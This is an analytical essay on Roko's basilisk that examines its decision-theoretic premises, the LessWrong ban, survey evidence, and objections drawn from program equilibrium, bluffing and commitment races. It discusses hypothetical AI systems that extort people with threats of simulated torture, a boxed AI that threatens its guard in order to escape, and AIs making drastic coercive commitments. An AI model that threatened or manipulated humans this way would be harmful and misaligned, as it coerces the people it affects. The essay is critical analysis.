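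In the second premise, Roko's word "precommitted" makes sense only if the system is updateless and will act as though it had bound itself before the donors made their choices. It couldn't actually have bound itself then, because it didn't exist. Without the second premise there is no threat, because a system that followed CDT would not punish the donors, just as a CDT Bob would not punish Alice.

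Commenters on Bensinger's post disagreed about whether Roko needed decision theory at all. One summarized the case against CEV by saying that it is dangerous because it is utilitarian, and utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good. On this view, Roko could have made his point with any standard thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. Others replied that his post was also a warning about decision theories that consider acausal effects, and that it was far more unsettling because its readers would be the ones to suffer. The commenter's summary supports a general worry about utilitarian AI but gives no reason to expect this particular atrocity, since punishing people for past choices serves the greater good only if the policy influenced those choices.

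The claim that enough people would comply must be about people who give because of the threat. The policy of punishing raises no extra money from someone who would have given all her money anyway, or from someone who has never thought about the system.

A system that arrived within the donors' lifetimes could punish them in person. One that arrived later would have to make copies of them, presumably by simulating them on a computer. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that Yudkowsky and many others on the forum held that an accurate simulation of a person is that person, and that she should therefore care about its fate as much as her own. The threat wouldn't work on a reader who doesn't care what happens to a simulation of her.

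Some retellings confuse Roko's argument with one he did not use, from Stuart Armstrong's February 2010 LessWrong post "The AI in a box boxes you". In that post, an AI locked up by its makers tells its guard that it will create many copies of him and torture them unless he lets it out, and adds that he may be one of the copies. This is an ordinary spoken threat, and it works even if the guard cares nothing for his copies, because he may himself be in immediate danger.

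### In what sense the conclusion binds

If the premises are true, they give a person a self-interested reason to comply, like the reason a mugger's knife gives her to hand over her wallet. They don't create a moral duty, and Roko himself thought the punishment would be unjust. Even if she has a duty to give all she can to reduce existential risk, that duty comes from the lives at stake and would be just as strong if nobody ever punished anyone.

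The strength of a prudential reason depends on the chance of harm. Let r be the amount by which refusing raises the chance that the system punishes her, D the cost to her of complying, and H the harm the punishment would do her. She has a prudential reason to comply only if r × H is greater than D. In his post, Roko asked readers to consider what would follow even if they put the probability at only 1%, and he later wrote of "1/500 type numbers". If r is one in 500, complying is prudent only if the punishment would be more than 500 times as bad for her as giving up the money.

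Torture that lasted long enough would pass this test at almost any probability, so people often compare the argument to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. The anthropologist Beth Singler discusses the comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning secular commitments that take a religious form.

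The reason also applies only to someone who is disposed to comply. As the table shows, Bob would leave Alice alone if he knew that she never pays. So if the argument applies to anyone who hears it, it applies only to people who would give in.

In a 2014 Slate article, David Auerbach made part of this point when he wrote, "The problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you." But he also claimed that the danger exists only for people who are committed to timeless decision theory, and that anyone who rejects the underlying theories is safe. This confuses the target's role with the threatener's. The threatener is the one who needs an acausal decision theory, because otherwise it would have no reason to follow through. A target who followed CDT would give the money if she were convinced that the system would exist and would otherwise punish her, since giving it would cause the system to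 spare her. If she followed FDT and thought the system could predict her accurately enough, given the size of the harm, she would refuse, as in mechanical blackmail.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* tells worried readers that "decision theories are not binding on humans" and compares the threat to a voodoo doll, which can hurt only someone who believes in it. Readers can decline to follow a decision theory, but their opinion of it matters less than what they would do if frightened. A threatener who could predict people would gain just as much from threatening someone who had never heard of timeless decision theory but would give in out of fear.

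### The reaction and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 24 July, according to the references in Singler's article. He called Roko an idiot and told him, partly in capital letters, not to think in detail about blackmailing superintelligences, because he believed only that could give them a motive to follow through. He thought people should obviously accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, although nobody had yet proved this formally within TDT. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject.

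In the same reply he explained that he wanted the ban to prevent nightmares, and that he did not want to "give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail" against people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he did either. In place of the discussion he left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that he hoped the ideas in it were false.

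The argument later took its name from "BLIT", a 1988 science-fiction story by David Langford in which an image called a basilisk kills anyone who looks at it. A commenter had noticed the resemblance, and in early 2011 another member called the argument "Roko's basilisk". "Basilisk" now also means any piece of information that harms the people who learn it.

Yudkowsky admitted within months that he had botched the ban, and said he should have privately asked Roko to take the post down without explaining why. Roko replied that he would have done so. In later Reddit comments, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly published it. He said he had never thought an AI following CEV would behave as Roko described, but had deleted the post because he feared that "some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard,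 and because nobody stood to gain from reading it.

By the time Yudkowsky gave this account, he had an interest in playing the episode down, but the account mostly fits what he wrote in 2010. Even then, he said only that Roko had "potentially" given superintelligences a stronger motive. His reaction is therefore good evidence that he thought some argument of this kind might work, but not that he accepted Roko's.

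At least one other researcher close to the institute agreed that the subject was risky. He had shared lodgings with Roko in Oxford while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university, and he wrote that the post drew on "garbled versions" of his work there. He thought there were fairly good reasons to expect the idea to do most readers more harm than good, though he called that estimate unstable. But he thought deleting the post had been a mistake, because it led more people to read about the argument.

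The ban lasted until October 2015, and until then RationalWiki was the main source of information about the argument. The deleted discussions had contained many objections to Roko's reasoning, so the ban also kept these from the people who were most worried. Distressed LessWrong readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help.

### Who believed it

The best-known evidence that the argument frightened people is a secondhand account from Roko. He wrote in the original discussion that one person at the institute had been "severely worried" by the possibility of punishment and had terrible nightmares, but wished to remain anonymous. Some critics later attributed this sentence to Yudkowsky because he had copied it into his reply.

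Roko took the danger seriously for at least a few months. In December 2010, in the discussion under *Best career models for doing research?*, he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He thought the harm was very unlikely, with a probability of about one in 500, but described this as "not a very small" probability. By 2020 he was comparing the argument to Pascal's wager and saying that it failed for the same reason.

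Auerbach's article in Slate gave a wider public the impression that the whole forum was afraid. He wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", meaning every assumption behind the argument. He didn't say how many, and neither he nor the writers who repeated the claim offered much evidence apart from the ban. The ban shows what one moderator feared, and it prevented members who rejected the argument from saying so on the forum.

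According to Bensinger, other members promptly rejected Roko's main points, both as a reason to support work on AI safety and as a reason to oppose it. He also notes that critics say people use the argument to raise money for AI research, but never cite anyone who has done so. Gwern, a long-standing member of the forum, reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who believed in it when they didn't know any believers.

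A commenter below Bensinger's post thought this account was incomplete. The commenter agreed that almost nobody accepted the argument as Roko had presented it, but said that many members thought something similar was plausible, and that Yudkowsky thought it plausible enough to ban. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post by an outsider who finds the idea absurd, leaves open how seriously anyone took it.

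The only figures come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, which RationalWiki reproduces. Of the 1,606 people who answered whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages may not hold for the whole readership. People can also feel anxious about an argument they think is bad, and RationalWiki reports that this was true of some of those who suffered most. The survey is good evidence that the argument troubled some readers, but it gives no sign that most were afraid of it or convinced by it.

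In 2025, The New York Times described Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small group known as the Zizians, as preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a passage from her blog in which she said she had come to believe that, if she kept trying to save the world, all the unfriendly AIs would join forces to torture her "until the end of the universe". This almost reverses Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The passage is direct evidence that LaSota came to fear punishment by future AIs, but not that a decision theory caused anything she or the people around her did.

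## Whether a future system could gain by threatening people now

Roko's argument depends on all six of its premises, so it fails if any one is false. Most critics have attacked two of them. One is that the system would punish people when it is too late to change what they did. The other is that people now can know enough about the system for its policy to affect their choices.

### Punishing people for what they have already done

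By the time a superintelligence exists, the people who might have helped build it will have either done so or not. Torturing them would use resources and bring nothing in return, so the system would have no reason to do it.

The usual reply is that this objection assumes causal decision theory. An updateless system judges its policy as a whole, so it might punish refusers for the same reason that it would pay Omega $100 after the coin landed heads. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky called the lack of any incentive to follow through the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's argument. But he added that most arguments against the view that rational agents must defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also challenge this objection.

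*many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a post arguing that even an updateless system couldn't have such a policy, because the system doesn't control its own source code and before anyone wrote that code "there was nothing there to not-update on". This argument is too hasty, because someone with a program's complete design could work out what it will do before anyone runs it, just as she can work out today what a calculator built next year will show for 6288 + 1048.

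The post is right, though, that the system doesn't choose the decision theory it starts with. A system that started with CDT would not rewrite itself to punish people who had already refused, because, like the AI trader in retro blackmail, it would see a reason to rewrite itself only to influence those who examine it afterwards. So the system would have to be updateless from the start, and nobody knows whether it would be.

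A CDT system might also carry out its threat if it suspected that it was only a model in Alice's head, since deciding to punish would then cause the real Alice to give in. But this works only if Alice can run the whole program in her head. A system that has just multiplied two 1,000-digit numbers can be fairly sure that it isn't such a model, because a person almost certainly couldn't do that calculation mentally.

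The objection therefore works against a CDT system but not against every possible system. Even an updateless system would gain only if its policy of punishing had brought in help it would not otherwise have had.

### Why a bluff would do better

Even an updateless system would rather make people believe in the punishment without punishing anyone. In the running example, a successful bluffer collects $1,000 from everyone who pays and never spends $5,000 on anyone who refuses. Yudkowsky compared this in 2014 to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who persuades the other to cooperate and then defects. The target needs very strong evidence about what the threatener will do to rule out a bluff.

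We can work out how good her evidence must be from the earlier condition for a threat to pay when some targets would pay a bluffer by mistake. Let t be the chance that she would see through a bluff and refuse. If she doesn't see through it, she treats the bluffer just as she would treat a threatener who follows through, and refuses with probability p. With demand D and cost of following through C, following through is better than bluffing only if

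t > p × C / ((1 − p) × D).

In the running example, if one target in ten refuses, following through is better than bluffing only if the target has a better than 56% chance of seeing through a bluff. If one in a hundred refuses, a 5% chance is enough. If the target has no chance of seeing through a bluff, following through is never better. The two are equally good if nobody refuses, because the threatener then never has to carry out the threat.

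*Translucent Players* (2016) finds a similar condition for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. She should cooperate only if α × β × b is greater than c, where α is the chance that the other player would detect a plan to defect, and β is the chance that he would otherwise cooperate. If α is zero, she should defect.

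A threatener who means to follow through therefore has a reason to let others inspect him, just as an honest business partner does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, the company takes everything, including the profit. She can't tell which it will do, so she walks away. The company then shows her enough of the code that she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out. In one equilibrium she runs the simulation five times in six, and the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, whereas both got nothing before.

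*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that someone who wants to be trusted might make his robot easier to understand, or even subsidise simulations of it. A future superintelligence can do neither for the people Roko had in mind, because they have to decide before it exists.

A frightened person might still comply with a threat on weak evidence that the system would carry it out. But she would comply with a bluff on the same evidence, so her fear gives the system no reason to punish anyone.

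### Programs that cooperate by proof

Computer programs can have the kind of evidence that Roko's argument needs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that in an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code and then chooses an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and it can include outcomes that are not equilibria when players choose actions directly.

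CliqueBot is the simplest example. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submitted a different program would face a defecting CliqueBot and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. However, a stray comment in one program's code is enough to make both defect.

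A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems with a program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

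Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to guess, because each search seems to depend on the other's result, so one might expect both to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question, himself included, got it wrong at first. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true", it can also prove A.

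1. Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If A has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true. Anyone can verify this from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove A.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This also works if the two FairBots use different programming languages, or even somewhat different axioms. Real computers can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch showed that the result still holds for programs that search only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

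Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which checks whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone, because it gains nothing by rewarding cooperation it would get anyway. Likewise, a threatener gains nothing from a policy of punishing if the target would give in whatever the threatener's policy was.

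With this kind of access, Alice could prove what Bob would do if she left him nothing, so his threat could work. Critch points out that a program in such a game benefits from its decision before making it, because the opponent has already read its code. This involves no influence backwards in time, but it works only if the opponent has code to read.

### What a person knows about an unbuilt mind

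People thinking about a future superintelligence can't read its code and have only a few general ideas about what it might want and how it might reason. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would try, since the only result would be to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

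*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players can do this, and random strategies are left aside, the only equilibrium outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

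Everything people alive now know about a future system is equally consistent with it punishing those who refuse to help and with it not punishing them. Testing its predecessors would not help much. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a program tested on some inputs can behave differently on all the others without the tester noticing. Nobody can run a test in which a superintelligence already exists and is deciding what to do about people who didn't help.

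The theorem alone doesn't rule out Roko's threat, because "pay" and "follow through if she refuses" are a Nash equilibrium in the running example as long as everyone pays. Once some targets refuse, the threatener does better by switching to a policy of not following through, and the targets can't detect the switch. Many people would refuse Roko's system, since most respondents to the 2016 survey had never felt anxious about it.

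Defenders of the argument can reply that a link between two agents needs much less than full source code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents who see only a single number measuring their similarity can achieve the same cooperative outcomes as agents who are fully transparent to each other. Some LessWrong members who still worry about the argument also say that a person needs to understand only the reasoning that decides whether a superintelligence punishes, not the whole superintelligence, and that this reasoning may be no more complicated than Roko's argument.

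The result about similarity is the better reply because it shows that a small amount of information can be enough. But the measure of similarity has to be calculated from the actual programs, so that a program that secretly switched to defecting would get a different number, and nobody can measure their similarity to a system that doesn't exist.

The other reply wrongly assumes that understanding an argument is enough to know that someone else will act on it. A superintelligence could understand Roko's reasoning and still reject it, perhaps because of a rule against torture or an objection that no human has thought of. A person would have to know about the rest of the system's mind to be confident that nothing would override the reasoning. Defenders answer that any sufficiently intelligent system would act on the argument if it is correct. But the argument is correct only if the system would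 gain by punishing people, and it would gain only if their choices depend on its actual policy, which is the point in dispute.

### Modelling in one direction

Even if people can't model a future system, it may be able to model them. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes acausal trade as possible without sending a message or influencing anyone. Being a certain kind of person is enough to let an opponent bargain with a model of that person's brain. A superintelligence with access to someone's letters and emails might predict their behavior very well.

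However, Bob, the future system, can gain by threatening Alice only if her choice also depends on his policy. If she can't read his code, she makes the same choice whether or not it contains the punishing rule. If Bob models her perfectly, he will discover this and know that punishing her gains him nothing. A better model of her doesn't help him unless she also has some information about him.

In Newcomb's problem and in mechanical blackmail, it seems to be enough for the other party to model the agent, because she can learn the other party's rule without modelling it in return. She learns how the predictor fills the box from the description of the problem, and what the blackmailer's program will do from his letter. Roko's system sends no letter, so a person today would have to learn its rule in some other way.

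Kovařík and colleagues find that one-sided simulation can even favour the player who is simulated. If someone pays the simulator more than simulating costs, it always simulates. In the resulting game, the simulated player commits to an action first and the simulator responds. A target who was going to refuse would in effect have committed herself to refusing, and the system's best response would be to save its $5,000.

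This result can't settle whether an updateless system could gain by threatening people now. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that has already failed. They acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. Against an updateless system, the target has to rely on the earlier point that her choice doesn't depend on the system's policy.

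### A threat that needs believers

The system has a reason to punish people who refuse only if enough people would comply, and people have a reason to comply only if the system would punish them for refusing. The argument would therefore be true partly because people accepted it.

This doesn't make the argument contradictory. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can be false until enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. In the same way, if people could see the system's policy, two outcomes could be stable. In one, people comply and the system would punish anyone who refused. In the other, nobody complies and the system punishes nobody.

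Even if most people reject the argument, that doesn't by itself defeat the threat, because the threat might need very few people to comply. A threatener with a credible threat breaks even when the chance of refusal is D / (D + C), where D is what it gains from one person's help and C is what it loses by punishing one refuser. For a superintelligence, C might be tiny compared with D. If D is a thousand times C, the threatener gains overall as long as one target in a thousand complies. Defenders add that the system could reduce its losses further by punishing only a small random fraction of refusers.

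The objection about bluffing still applies, however few resources the punishment takes. If the same people would comply whether or not the system would really punish anyone, the system does best not to punish. Punishing could benefit it only if the choices of people who believe the threat depended on what it would actually do, and so far there don't seem to be any such people.

Roko's argument is circular, and so is the reasoning of two FairBots, which Löb's theorem shows will cooperate. That proof works only because both programs have a rule to cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. A similar proof of punishment in Roko's case would need the target to have a rule to give in on finding a proof of punishment, so it fails for a target without one.

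The circularity therefore refutes the claim that every rational person who hears the argument must comply. Someone who expects many others to comply has less reason to feel safe, since her refusal alone would hardly change whether a general policy of punishing was worthwhile. She is safer if the system predicts people individually, because it would have no reason to threaten her if it foresaw that she would refuse.

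Participants in LessWrong discussions have described a version that needs no acausal reasoning. Suppose a group sets out to build a machine that will torture anyone who didn't contribute, and others join because they fear the group will succeed. The machine can follow any decision theory, or none, because its builders have written the punishment into it. A CDT agent who expected the group to succeed would have a reason to join.

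If people said they would build a machine that punishes others, they would be making a real threat to other people. But nobody has to build the machine, and nobody would suffer if it were never built. The builders would also have a reason to bluff, because they would gain nothing by leaving the punishment in once the machine was working.

### Rival systems and tiny probabilities

These objections might still leave a small chance that refusing would lead to punishment. Pascal's critics pointed out that a god might punish believers rather than reward them. Similarly, future systems could make opposite demands. In the short story *Roko's Wager* (Roth, 2022), the basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped create it, because they brought it into a world of boredom and pain.

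Whether the threats cancel is partly a matter of arithmetic. As before, let r be the amount by which refusing raises the chance of punishment by the system that wants help. Let k be the amount by which complying raises the chance of punishment by a rival. If both would do the same harm H, and complying costs D, the target has a reason to comply only if

(r − k) × H > D.

The threats cancel completely only if r and k are equal, and there is no particular reason they should be. Suppose r is ten in a million and k is nine in a million. Without the rival, complying would be worthwhile if the harm were more than 100,000 times as bad as complying. With the rival, the harm must be more than a million times as bad, so the case for complying is ten times weaker but still exists.

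Some rival systems don't weaken the case for complying. If a rival would punish everyone who failed to help it, and the target was never going to help it, she faces that punishment whether or not she helps the first system. A rival counts against complying only if it would treat people who helped the first system worse than people who did nothing. It might have reason to do this to discourage people from building its competitors. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky mentions a milder way to oppose the threat, which is for a friendly AI to undo the effects of what people did under real blackmail, so that blackmailers gain nothing.

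Defenders reply that a system demanding help is more likely than one that punishes helpers, so k is smaller than r. They have a point, because a system can pursue almost any goal more easily if it exists, whereas Roth's basilisk needs an unusual grievance. *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* also includes a comment that probably few of the vast number of possible superintelligences will ever physically exist.

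Even someone sure that the system wanted help would not know what would count as help. Roko's system wanted donations to reduce existential risk. A system that cared only about existing sooner might prefer donations to speed up AI development, which some of those donors would have thought increased the risk. The same donation could satisfy one system and provoke the other, and the donor would have to guess which was more likely to exist. The many-gods objection is therefore a better argument that r − k might be negative than that it is zero.

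Infinite punishments make the objection stronger. If H is infinite, any positive r makes the expected loss from refusing infinite, but any positive k does the same for complying. Expected utility then gives no way to choose between refusing and complying.

The finite version of the problem is called Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands something over. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm is so large that complying still has the higher expected utility. The paper's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone tells it that he controls an infinite universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. Even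 if the AI puts the probability at one in a trillion, it will give in. The paper suggests that an AI might want to change its utility function to protect itself from such threats.

Some defenders of Roko's argument reason like the paperclip AI, saying that nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture, however unlikely it is. Someone who followed this rule consistently would have to obey any stranger who described a worse torture than the last one. One common way to avoid this is to make the probability fall at least as fast as the claimed harm grows, so that a threat to do twice the harm is at most half as credible. Another is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If the worst possible outcome is only a million times as bad as giving up the money, a probability below one in a million can never justify paying. However, the first approach may require someone to keep disbelieving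 a huge claim despite strong evidence, and the second implies that beyond some point further suffering hardly matters.

Other defenders reject the comparison because their system is not an arbitrary invention. It would arise on this planet, perhaps within decades, from the work of people who had heard the argument. In one LessWrong exchange, a worried reader thought his response to the argument almost certainly changed the probability of something significant by more than one in 1,000. A sceptic put the chance at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The sceptic reasoned that a future system would need a detailed enough record of his brain, a reason to simulate him, and a reason to torture the copy rather than do something more useful with it, and that the torture would happen only if no other system intervened.

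Neither had much evidence for an exact figure, but the sceptic's method is better because it separates the steps. It is also important that the estimate of r differs from the chance that some future AI will torture people. Someone might put that chance at 1% and still think r is practically zero, because they expect the AI to choose its victims for reasons unrelated to whether those people helped build it.

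### A benevolent system and a selfish one

Yudkowsky objected that a system following CEV wouldn't torture anyone. Whether that is true depends on what people would want if they knew more. Roko replied that a strict utilitarian would accept the torture of a few to save many. But a utilitarian system's choice would also depend on whether it had a better way to get the same help.

One LessWrong commenter asked about a system that rewards those who tried to create it and leaves everyone else alone. If only ten people in a thousand would comply, a system that punishes refusal would have to punish 990 people, while one that rewards compliance would have to reward only ten. A benevolent system would also count the rewards as good in themselves and the punishments as bad. People might not believe in the rewards any more than in the punishments, and a promise of reward might move them less than a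 threat of torture, but the system would still need a strong reason to prefer torture.

Most current defenders avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that the system is benevolent. They imagine a system with some other goal, which it can achieve more fully if it exists sooner or in more possible worlds. Such a system might have no scruples about torture. But this gives up Roko's reason for thinking that well-meaning people would build the system, and therefore his case against CEV. The objections about bluffing and knowledge apply equally to a selfish system.

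Defenders are right that nobody has proved such a threat impossible. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he was withholding some further objections in case the ones he gave had an exploitable flaw. A participant in *worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong discussion of advice for anxious readers, complained that the advice dealt with feelings but left the underlying question open. The participant thought the reason to stop thinking about the question was that nobody can find out much more with reasonable effort.

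### The reader as a simulated copy

In one variant of the argument, the future system creates many simulations of people who are considering Roko's argument, and punishes every simulated person who decides not to help. The copies don't have to be exact, as long as they can't tell that they are simulations. A person reading the argument now can't be sure that she isn't one of them. Like the guard in Armstrong's story about the AI in a box, she may be in immediate danger herself, so even a CDT agent who didn't care about her copies would have a reason to comply.

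How likely she is to be a copy depends partly on how she counts. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a system will make 99 copies of her. One method divides that 1% equally among the 100 versions of her, which makes the chance that she is a copy 0.99%. Another weights each possible world by its probability times the number of versions of her in it. The world with no copies gets a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the world with 99 copies gets 0.01 × 100 = 1, of which the copies account for 0.99. The chance that she is a copy is then 0.99/1.99, or almost 50%. The second method makes the threat much more alarming, but it has the familiar weakness that a mugger could frighten her simply by claiming there will be more copies, since that raises the probability she must give to being one.

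In the variant where a person suspects she might be a simulated copy, the threat doesn't depend on her caring about her copies, but the variant doesn't give the system a reason to make them. A copy can't help create the system, because the system already exists. Only the original could have helped, and her suspicion would have influenced her whether or not the system ever made any copies. The system would therefore do better to save the resources it would use to make them.

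## Why neither side's commitment is stable

In the running example, the threatener loses money if more than one target in six refuses, and the target does better by refusing if fewer than 10% of threateners threaten regardless of what they predict. Each calculation treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. Neither side can assume this if both are updateless, because each then chooses its policy partly for its effect on the other side.

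### A game between two policies

Suppose the threatener can either threaten everyone and always follow through, or threaten only the targets he expects to pay. The target can either refuse every threat or pay only those threateners who make threats whether or not they expect payment. Each can tell which policy the other follows. The table lists the threatener's result first.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays those who threaten regardless |
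|---|---|---|
| Threatens regardless | −$5,000, −$10,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 |
| Threatens only if he predicts payment | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

In the bottom right cell, he foresees that she wouldn't pay him, because he isn't someone who threatens regardless, so he makes no threat.

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by switching policy alone. In one, he threatens regardless of her policy and she pays $1,000. He would lose that income if he stopped, and she would lose $10,000 if she refused. In the other, she refuses everyone and he makes no threat. Threatening her would cost him $5,000, and she has nothing to gain by changing. If he threatens regardless and she refuses everyone, he loses $5,000 and she loses $10,000. Each would be better off giving way, but would prefer that the other did.

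The game of Chicken has the same difficulty. Two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both.

Two standard tests that game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria give opposite results here. Selten's test rules out empty threats, so it favours the outcome in which the target keeps her money. The other test discards any policy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Refusing everyone fails this test because it does no better than the target's other policy if the threatener is selective, and $9,000 worse if he threatens regardless. Once refusing everyone is discarded, the target pays.

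The outcome depends on who responds to whom. If the target settles her policy first and the threatener responds to it, she refuses all threats and he leaves her alone. If he settles his first, he threatens regardless of her policy and she pays. Both respond rationally in either case, so rationality alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

### Committing before thinking about the other side

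Each side therefore wants the other to respond to its commitment. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the commitment races problem. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it has considered the other's commitments.

Kokotajlo considers agents who judge their options purely by the consequences, ignoring how they came to face those options. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to anyone who has already committed. Such an agent has reason to commit before it learns what others have done, since it will yield if it learns that a rival has already committed. It also has reason to think carefully before committing to anything drastic, but a rival who thinks less may commit first. These agents are therefore pushed to commit while they are still ignorant, even though they would all be better off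 thinking for longer.

Commitments made in ignorance can clash even when each side means only to defend itself. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of a fair bargain. One standard, the Nash solution, picks the division with the largest product of the two gains. The other, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

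Suppose the two systems have $100 to divide, and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $33.33 and the second $66.67, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first system insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their claims add up to $116.67. Each regards the other as a bully and punishes it. The rival baselines for what counts as a threat could cause the same conflict, since a demand may be extortion on one baseline and fair on another.

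Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo doubts this is much comfort, because an AI system might make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and might convince others more easily than a person can that the commitment is real. It might also care less about its reputation. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

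### What "earlier" means without communication

If agents don't communicate, one is first when the other takes its policy into account before choosing a response, regardless of when each commits. Suppose Bob is a program that will run after Alice has made her choices. He is still first if she reads his code and then decides how to respond. She is first if he chose his policy by working out what she would do. If neither has considered the other, neither is first, and both may be stubborn. If each waits to find out what the other will do, neither ever decides, like two programs that keep simulating each other.

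An agent can lose its advantage by reasoning about its opponent. Working out the opponent's incentives may teach it a good deal, and an agent that tends to yield to whatever it discovers would have done better to stop sooner. This happened to the UDT agent in Slepnev's number game, which predicted that the human would write 9 and had to settle for $1.

Racing looks less attractive to agents who know that they reason alike. If a threatener thinks less to get ahead, a target who reasons the same way will too, and neither gains a lead. An agent who follows an acausal decision theory should take this into account, as it does when it plays against its twin. But a threatener and a target are in different positions and may hold different beliefs, so neither can count on the other to make the same choice.

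### How different priors produce a clash

Updatelessness doesn't end the race, according to the researcher Martín Soto, because two updateless agents with different priors can choose policies that clash.

Suppose the threatener believes that 10% of targets refuse everyone and that the rest would pay if his policy were to threaten regardless of what they do. That policy is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400 on average, so he adopts it. The target believes that 5% of threateners will threaten her whatever she does, and that the rest will leave her alone if she refuses everyone but will exploit her if she doesn't. Refusing everyone costs her 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 on average, while being willing to pay costs $1,000, so she refuses everyone.

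When they meet, he loses $5,000 and she loses $10,000. Neither has miscalculated. Discovering that the other is stubborn doesn't help, because each had already considered that case and accepted the loss.

Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents don't need to fear information, because they react to anything they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that such an agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. If the target lets her choice depend on whether the threatener is stubborn, she can avoid the $10,000 loss, but she gives him a reason to be stubborn. If she doesn't, she removes that reason but suffers the loss if he is stubborn anyway.

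Soto knows of no rule for making this choice that works for every prior. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

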